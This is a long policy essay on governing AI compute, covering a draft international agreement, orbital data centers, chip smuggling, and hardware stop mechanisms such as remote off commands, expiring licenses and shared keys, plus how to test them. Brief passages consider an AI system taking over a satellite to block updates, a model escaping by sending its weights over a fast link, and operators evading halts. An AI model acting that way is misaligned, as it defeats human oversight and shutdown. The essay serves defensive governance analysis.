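Large data centers could stay where they are, under the same owners. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. The draft would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². By Epoch AI's estimate, training Grok 4 took about 500 times the upper limit. Covenant-72B, the largest of the recent training runs conducted over the internet, took about half the upper limit and would have needed approval.

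The draft agreement would mostly leave existing models running, so it would not by itself halt a deployment. But it would give officials a register of the world's larger clusters and a right to enter them, both of which they now lack. It would also require chips to be off whenever inspectors could not rule out prohibited use.

MIRI concedes that governments do not yet want such an agreement. Its *Summary* (2026) suggests working up to one in stages, starting with a promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and with each country tracking its own chips. Salib's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) proposes using the chip supply as leverage. He argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten to restrict trade to get both countries to slow down.

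### Underground, dispersed and orbital sites under the agreement

An underground data center could comply fairly easily, like any other registered building, if its owner declared the site and let inspectors in. Being underground would matter only if a country hid the site. MIRI expects inspectors to find clusters of 10,000 chips relatively easily and is unsure about clusters of 1,000. It thinks clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find, and its own threshold is 16.

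Dispersed computing conflicts with the agreement more directly, because the draft gathers chips into few enough places to monitor. It counts machines that work together over a network as one cluster, even if each is small. Such links are hard to prove, so MIRI revised the definition in April 2026, as it explains in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). A cluster would now also count if it had more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI expects the change to make a secret network more expensive and force its organizers to use many more sites, each of which someone could report. The agreement would still allow a few small computers to run a published model, which, according to the draft, nobody can prevent.

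Orbital data centers would fare worst under the agreement, since inspectors cannot reach a satellite at all, let alone within 12 hours of an airport. Each of SpaceX's planned satellites would also count as a cluster, because a single rack of 72 modern AI chips far exceeds the threshold. A fleet of 10,000 would therefore add 10,000 sites to the register. A strict reading of the agreement would keep AI chips out of orbit. The technical body could make an exception for satellites that inspectors had examined and fitted with monitoring equipment before launch. It could check this before each launch, which would count as a transfer of chips and need its approval.

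Satellites already in orbit when the agreement began would be harder to deal with, because their operators could not bring the chips to a declared site. An operator might have to destroy the chips by sending the satellites into the atmosphere. The descent from SpaceX's lower orbits takes three months, so the company would have to start almost at once to finish within the 120 days.

### Smuggling, efficiency and rival suppliers

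Chips are small and valuable, and buyers have already smuggled many past American controls. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At one to two kilowatts each, that would be 750,000 to 1.5 million chips. Members of Congress are examining whether officials mishandled an investigation involving Nvidia and diverted chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Monitoring at the factory should catch more than sales records do, but if even one ten-thousandth of the smuggled total got through, that would be 75 to 150 chips, several times MIRI's threshold. Limits on launches don't have this problem, because nobody can smuggle a satellite into orbit.

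Better algorithms could undermine the limits even if no chips went missing. *An International Agreement* cites an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, one H100 could do work that takes 16 today in about two and a half years. In December 2025, MIRI published an analysis suggesting that the yearly factor might be as high as 60 for developers catching up with abilities others have already reached. For them, one H100 could replace 16 after about eight months.

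The same trend could more than offset the decline of an orbital fleet. After five years without launches, the fleet would have 62 percent of its chips, but each could do 3⁵, or 243, times as much training. In effect, the fleet could do about 150 times as much training as when launches stopped. The draft therefore also restricts research on more efficient training, because limits on chips and launches would otherwise work only temporarily. This restriction is probably the draft's most controversial part.

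Countries could also make their own chips. China already produces some notable AI chips, and every new export control gives it another reason to expand production. MIRI wants China inside the agreement partly for this reason. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, factories and cloud services could still detect and deter dangerous projects in countries that stay out. That seems plausible for a country that has to import its chips. But if China refused to join, it could supply its own developers and other holdouts.

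### Power over the launch pad

Controlling AI through launches would give a few people a great deal of power over it. Today California, the European Union and any county with a data center have some influence over the companies that build AI. Leicht expects much of this influence to pass to the federal agencies that license rockets and radio links, and to the authorities at a few launch sites. One site, Starbase in Texas, is a company town whose mayor is a SpaceX executive. Residents who can now block a data center near their homes would have no similar power over a satellite.

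SpaceX would also gain power, because it could charge rival AI developers high prices for launches or refuse to carry their satellites. The US government also depends on SpaceX to launch astronauts and military satellites, which would make the company harder for officials to restrain. Grounding every Starship to stop one AI fleet could do a lot of harm to bystanders.

Officials could reduce that harm by refusing particular payloads instead of grounding the rockets. The FAA already reviews what a rocket will carry, and Congress could add a test to that review for satellites with many AI chips. Congress could also require officials to publish their reasons and allow a court to review them, which would make it harder for a president to use launch licenses to punish a company for something unrelated.

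## Building in a stop mechanism and testing it

A government that reviews satellites before launch could also require a reliable way to stop their chips. Engineers call such a function a hardware-enabled mechanism if it is part of the chip or its housing. Nvidia says its chips contain no kill switches, and no one has yet built the most secure designs. Simpler equipment could provide part of this function sooner, but only if the operator installs it before launch and someone tests it.

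### Why the mechanism has to come first

If a stop command fails at a data center on the ground, officials can send an electrician. Nobody can add or repair a switch on a satellite after launch. The operator can still send new software, but an intruder or an AI system that had taken over the satellite could block the update. Leicht wants the mechanism in place early, and also wants governments to decide in advance who may use it, because a switch assembled during a crisis could end up under the control of an unconstrained executive.

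On the ground, chips without a stop mechanism will stay in use long after new chips have one, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every 10 months. If that continued and every new chip had a mechanism, the new chips would provide three-quarters of the total after 20 months, but the old ones would still provide as much computing power as all of Nvidia's chips do today. There are almost no old chips in orbit, so a rule adopted now could cover nearly every satellite.

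Chip companies may not be ready before the first AI satellites launch. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop the necessary security. If they started in December 2026, they would finish between June 2028 and December 2030, after SpaceX's planned launch of its first AI satellite in late 2027. The first satellites would need something simpler, such as a separate circuit that controls the servers' electricity.

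### How the main designs work

The simplest design is a remote off command. An authority signs a stop order with a secret key, a receiver on the satellite checks the signature, and a switch cuts the power to the AI servers. Many satellites already have a decoder that can carry out a few emergency commands without the flight computer. A similar circuit could cut the servers' power even if an intruder had taken over that computer.

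Such a command takes effect within seconds and stops the chips only when someone sends it, but it has to reach them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie et al., 2025) points out that a chip's owner controls which signals reach the chip and can block an order to stop. The owner of an underground data center could do this by unplugging a cable.

An expiring license avoids the problem because the chip stops unless it receives permission to continue. Petrie describes the cycle in four steps:

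1. The chip generates a random number and sends it to the authority, probably through the chip's owner.
2. If the authority approves, it signs the number with its secret key and sends back the result, which is the license.
3. The chip checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
4. Every operation uses up some of the allowance. At zero, the chip stops performing an essential task, such as routing data.

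The number is different each time, so the owner cannot reuse an old license. The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. Blocking the messages only makes the chip stop sooner.

Petrie would put thousands of these circuits in every chip, each controlling a small part of its work. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the parts they control. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use about half a percent of the transistors in an Nvidia H100. Petrie has published only a design, not a working chip.

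Measuring the allowance in operations could delay a halt, because a chip that runs slowly takes longer to use it up. An allowance that lasts a day at full speed lasts ten days at a tenth of the speed. The chip does no extra work in that time, but it stops much later than officials might expect. A license that expires at a set time would be more predictable, but the chip would need a clock that its owner could not slow down. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also considers letting a chip run at reduced capacity after its license expires, which would disrupt customers less but would not halt the chip.

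A contact-loss switch is simpler than a license. Each valid signal from the control center restarts a timer, and the switch cuts the servers' power if the timer runs out. Leicht suggests such a switch in case a constellation cuts off its own communications. The switch would not stop an operator that defied the government and kept sending the signal, but a license can, because an outside authority has to approve each renewal.

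Spacecraft have carried similar timers for decades. In April 1978, controllers forgot about Voyager 2's timer and sent the spacecraft no commands for a week. The timer ran out and, as designed, switched the spacecraft to its backup radio receiver. The main receiver failed permanently soon after the spacecraft switched back to it, and Voyager 2 has relied on its faulty backup ever since.

Location reporting can help officials find a chip, though it does not stop one. Software can check a chip's claimed location by timing its replies. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. Location reporting is useful against hidden or scattered data centers but adds little in orbit, where satellites' positions are usually public.

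### From proposals to products

In a CNAS report, Aarne, Fist and Withers proposed adding a security module to every high-performance data center chip. The module would block the chip unless the chip's software was up to date and any required license was valid. Chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple already had many of the necessary features in 2024. Apple, for example, uses them to keep unauthorized apps off iPhones. But manufacturers had not generally designed these features to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. The three therefore recommended starting with software updates for exported chips, then making chips that show signs of tampering, and later chips that resist it.

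Ten days after that report, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND published a study of two mechanisms for limiting how buyers use American-designed chips. According to their abstract, reprinted in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, they analyzed possible attacks and defenses. The study's subtitle refers to exempting chips from export controls, which would give manufacturers a commercial reason to include the mechanisms.

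*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) extended licensing to a worldwide pause on AI development. Chips would renew their licenses electronically or through people, so an underground site without a network connection could receive its licenses by courier, though a satellite could not.

Nvidia's main product in this area, Fleet Intelligence, only monitors chips. Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling (Newsroom America, *Media Monitor*, 2026). *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. It covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location partly from signal delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas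 Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). Epoch AI's data includes 20.2 million advanced chips, so the software covers only about half a percent of that number.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips that companies ship abroad. The methods the draft allows are facility inspections, company statements and location signals from the chips.

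In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia had privately told him it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

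On December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the annual defense bill. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, the sponsors needed no further approvals. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, more cautiously describes the step as a signal of support. The Act is not yet law, but it has a good chance because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

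Even if the bill passes, none of the three tracking methods would stop a chip from running. Like existing export controls, the bill would probably not cover satellites that SpaceX launches from the United States.

### How long a license should last

Suppose each satellite's license lasts T hours, and the satellite gets a new one only when the old one runs out. If officials refuse all renewals, the last satellite stops within T hours. If the expiry times are spread evenly, satellites stop after T/2 hours on average, and the share still running after *t* hours is:

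share still running = 1 − *t*/T

A lost connection has the same effect as a refusal, so an outage of T hours would also stop every satellite, even if the model were harmless. The table compares two licenses for a fleet of 1,000 satellites. The outage in the last two rows lasts 2.5 hours, as Starlink's did in July 2025.

| | One-hour license | One-week license |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to stop after a refusal | 30 minutes | 3.5 days |
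| Time until the last satellite stops | 1 hour | 7 days |
| Satellites still running after 24 hours | 0 | about 857 |
| Satellites that stop during the outage | 1,000 | about 15 |
| Work lost in the outage | 2,000 satellite-hours | about 19 satellite-hours |

A one-hour license would also depend heavily on laser links, because without them it could expire before the satellite next passed over a ground station. A one-week license would rarely interrupt harmless work, but a dangerous model could do a lot of damage in a week.

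Renewing licenses early does not remove the trade-off. If satellites held one-week licenses and renewed them every day, each would always have at least six days left. The fleet would survive any outage shorter than six days, but no satellite would stop until at least six days after officials refused to renew its license. On any renewal schedule, if every satellite is sure to survive an outage of a given length, all of them may keep running for at least that long after a refusal.

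The best arrangement is probably a remote off command for speed, with a license as a backup for satellites that fail to shut down. The license could then last 24 hours and be renewed every 12. The fleet would keep running through an outage of up to 12 hours, and the last satellite would stop within a day of a refusal. The authority would have to avoid issuing several licenses in advance, because the operator could save them up. If officials became worried about a model, they could start issuing shorter licenses, although those already issued would remain valid.

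Even with a one-hour license, a model could escape because its weights could be sent over a fast link within minutes. Officials would therefore also have to cut the satellites' connections, which would also prevent the satellites from renewing their licenses.

### Nvidia's objection and other risks

Nvidia made the best-known case against these mechanisms in an August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The post argued that a built-in kill switch creates a single point of failure, invites hackers and undermines trust in American technology. Nvidia's chips run medical scanners and air-traffic radar as well as AI models. The company compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake.

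NVIDIA also cited the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip from 1993 that gave the government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it. The best-known flaw, which Matt Blaze discovered in 1994, let users keep the encryption while defeating the government's access. A similar flaw in a stop mechanism would let an operator evade a halt. Clipper's history is a strong reason to let outsiders test a design before anyone relies on it.

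Some of Nvidia's objections do not apply to the designs CNAS and Petrie describe. Those mechanisms would be public, and CNAS would use them mainly on data center chips, so most medical scanners would be unaffected. A hospital that rented computing from a data center could still lose access to its software. Nvidia now requires some customers to run tracking software, but remotely disabling a chip is a much greater power than tracking it.

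The warning about a single point of failure applies most strongly to the keys. Someone who stole the key for a remote off command could stop an entire fleet. A stolen key for issuing licenses would let the thief keep a forbidden model running, but not directly shut anyone down. To stop a fleet that runs on licenses, attackers would have to block the renewals, for example by disabling the server that issues them.

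In Petrie's main design, the manufacturer permanently builds the key that checks signatures into the chip. If someone stole the matching secret key, nobody could replace the built-in key on a satellite already in orbit. Petrie suggests giving each batch of chips a different key to limit the damage. Losing every copy of a secret key would be just as serious, because the chips that depend on it would stop permanently, so Petrie also recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places.

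A mechanism could also stop chips by accident. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand, which nobody could do in orbit. Petrie's thousands of circuits add another risk, because a single failed circuit could make the chip's results wrong. If each chip needs all 10,000 of its circuits, each circuit's chance of failing must be below about one in a million for 99 percent of chips to keep working. Chip designers routinely work around faulty parts, but they would need to show that the same methods work for these circuits.

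Physical tampering is a smaller problem in orbit than on the ground. The operator of an underground site could spend months working on the chips with lasers and microscopes, while nobody can touch a satellite after launch. Inspectors could examine the satellite beforehand and seal it until liftoff, so a fairly simple power switch might be secure enough for a satellite but too weak for a data center in a hostile country. Software attacks would remain possible in both places.

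A government could also abuse the mechanism to punish a company or pressure another country. Petrie and his co-authors distinguish rules that apply to every chip from licenses that an authority can refuse to one owner. General rules leave less room for favoritism, but halting one system requires the power to refuse a license, so the safeguards have to come from the people who control the keys.

Withholding a license for a whole chip would stop every program on it, including other customers' work. Petrie suggests that future licenses could cover only specific model weights. A list of approved models would work better than a list of banned ones, because anyone could get around a ban by slightly changing the weights. But companies would then need permission for every new version, which would give the authority much more power.

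### Who should hold the keys

If only the operator holds the keys, the mechanism does not help when the operator refuses to stop. H.R. 9917 would require covered companies to maintain the ability to shut down their systems, but it would not give officials their own keys. CNAS suggests that the manufacturer or a regulator could issue licenses. Either would then have power over a whole industry, and foreign customers might not want to depend on an American company or agency.

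Several holders could share control. Suppose each license needs signatures from three of five holders, such as a regulator, a court, the manufacturer and two allied governments. A thief would need three keys to keep a forbidden model running. Stopping the fleet would require three holders to refuse, because the other two could not issue a license by themselves. In general:

refusals needed = number of holders − signatures required + 1

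If all five had to sign, any one of them could stop the fleet by refusing. That might suit two rival governments that each wanted a veto, but either could also use it to shut down the other's satellites during an unrelated dispute.

Requiring every signature would make accidents much more likely too. Suppose each holder is unavailable 1 percent of the time, independently of the others. With hourly renewals, a system that needed all five signatures would fail to renew about 430 times a year, while one that needed three of five would fail about once in 12 years. Real failures would be more common because holders may depend on the same software or networks.

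Since 2010, ICANN, the organization that coordinates internet domain names, has required at least three of seven keyholders to take part before its staff can use an important key. They normally meet about four times a year. In February 2020, a faulty lock on a safe delayed one of these meetings by several days. The internet kept working because ICANN prepares its signatures well in advance, but a fleet whose licenses lasted only one hour would have stopped.

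Keyholders could sign one-week licenses in a guarded room, with the keys on a machine that never connects to the internet. One-hour licenses would need an automatic, connected system, which would be easier to attack. That is another reason to use a remote off command for speed and a longer license as a backup.

Leicht worries that remote oversight would concentrate power, and shared keys only partly address this. If one president could appoint or dismiss most of the keyholders, five keys would provide little more protection than one. At least some keyholders should be independent of the executive, and a court should be able to review a refusal soon afterward.

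### What to require before approval

Nuclear reactors have some of the best-tested stop mechanisms. In many reactors, electromagnets hold control rods above the core. Cutting the current releases the rods, which fall into the core within a few seconds and stop the chain reaction. A loss of power therefore stops the reactor, just as a missing license stops a chip. After refueling, operators time how long the rods take to fall before they restart the reactor. The system has usually worked, and its few failures show what an AI regulator should test.

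On February 25, 1983, both automatic shutdown breakers failed to open at the Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey. They were supposed to back each other up, but the same type of part stuck in both. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about 30 seconds later. Investigators then found that the breakers had also failed three days earlier, which nobody had noticed because an operator had pressed the manual button at almost the same moment. An AI regulator should test each mechanism separately, because if the remote off command and the license operate together, a successful shutdown may hide the failure of one of them.

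Three years earlier, at the Browns Ferry 3 reactor in Alabama, 76 of 185 control rods failed to go in fully when operators gave the command. They needed several attempts and about 15 minutes to insert the rest. They knew the shutdown was incomplete because instruments showed the position of each rod. A satellite operator should have to provide similar evidence that each satellite has shut down, preferably from a power sensor that the AI servers and their software cannot alter. Infrared observations could provide a rough outside check. At data centers on the ground, inspectors could compare electricity use with the temperature of the cooling water.

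When SpaceX's Starship went out of control on its first full test flight, in April 2023, its self-destruct system fired, but the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up. That was too slow, and SpaceX redesigned the system before the next flight. A regulator should therefore time a complete shutdown on working satellites, from the official decision until the last chip shuts down, and compare the result with a limit set beforehand. Testing could start on the ground, then move to one satellite, the roughly 50 satellites from one launch, and finally the whole fleet. Some tests should happen without warning, at night, or with the usual laser route switched off.

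A successful shutdown can still cause harm if nobody has planned for what follows. At Fukushima in 2011, the three operating reactors shut down correctly after the earthquake, but their fuel kept producing heat. The tsunami then knocked out most of the backup power for cooling, and all three cores melted. An AI operator should identify the hospitals, banks and other services that depend on its model and prove that these services can switch to a backup. It should also show that its satellites can steer and avoid collisions without the AI servers. Because the servers are a satellite's main source of heat, the operator must also keep the cooling liquid from freezing when they stop.

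The reviewers should not work for the operator or the manufacturer. CNAS recommends paying outside experts to attack the mechanisms and offering public prizes for finding flaws. Petrie suggests taking apart a sample of finished chips to check that the factory has not added a way to bypass the circuits. The reviewers also need time to examine the keys, the software and the command center, because a mistake in any of them could affect every satellite at once.

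Drills alone cannot prove that those shared parts are reliable. If *n* drills all succeed, the highest failure rate still consistent with the results, at 95 percent confidence, is:

highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After ten perfect drills, the command system could still fail 26 percent of the time, and after 20 it could still fail 14 percent of the time. Individual satellites are easier to assess, because three drills with 1,000 satellites provide 3,000 tests. If every satellite stopped each time and their failures were independent, the failure rate per satellite would probably be below 0.1 percent.

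These results apply only to the system the operator tested. A software update, a new type of satellite or a change of keyholders could introduce a new fault, so the operator should repeat the relevant tests after each one, as well as on a regular schedule. If a fleet failed a drill, the regulator could block further launches until the operator fixed the problem and passed a repeat drill.
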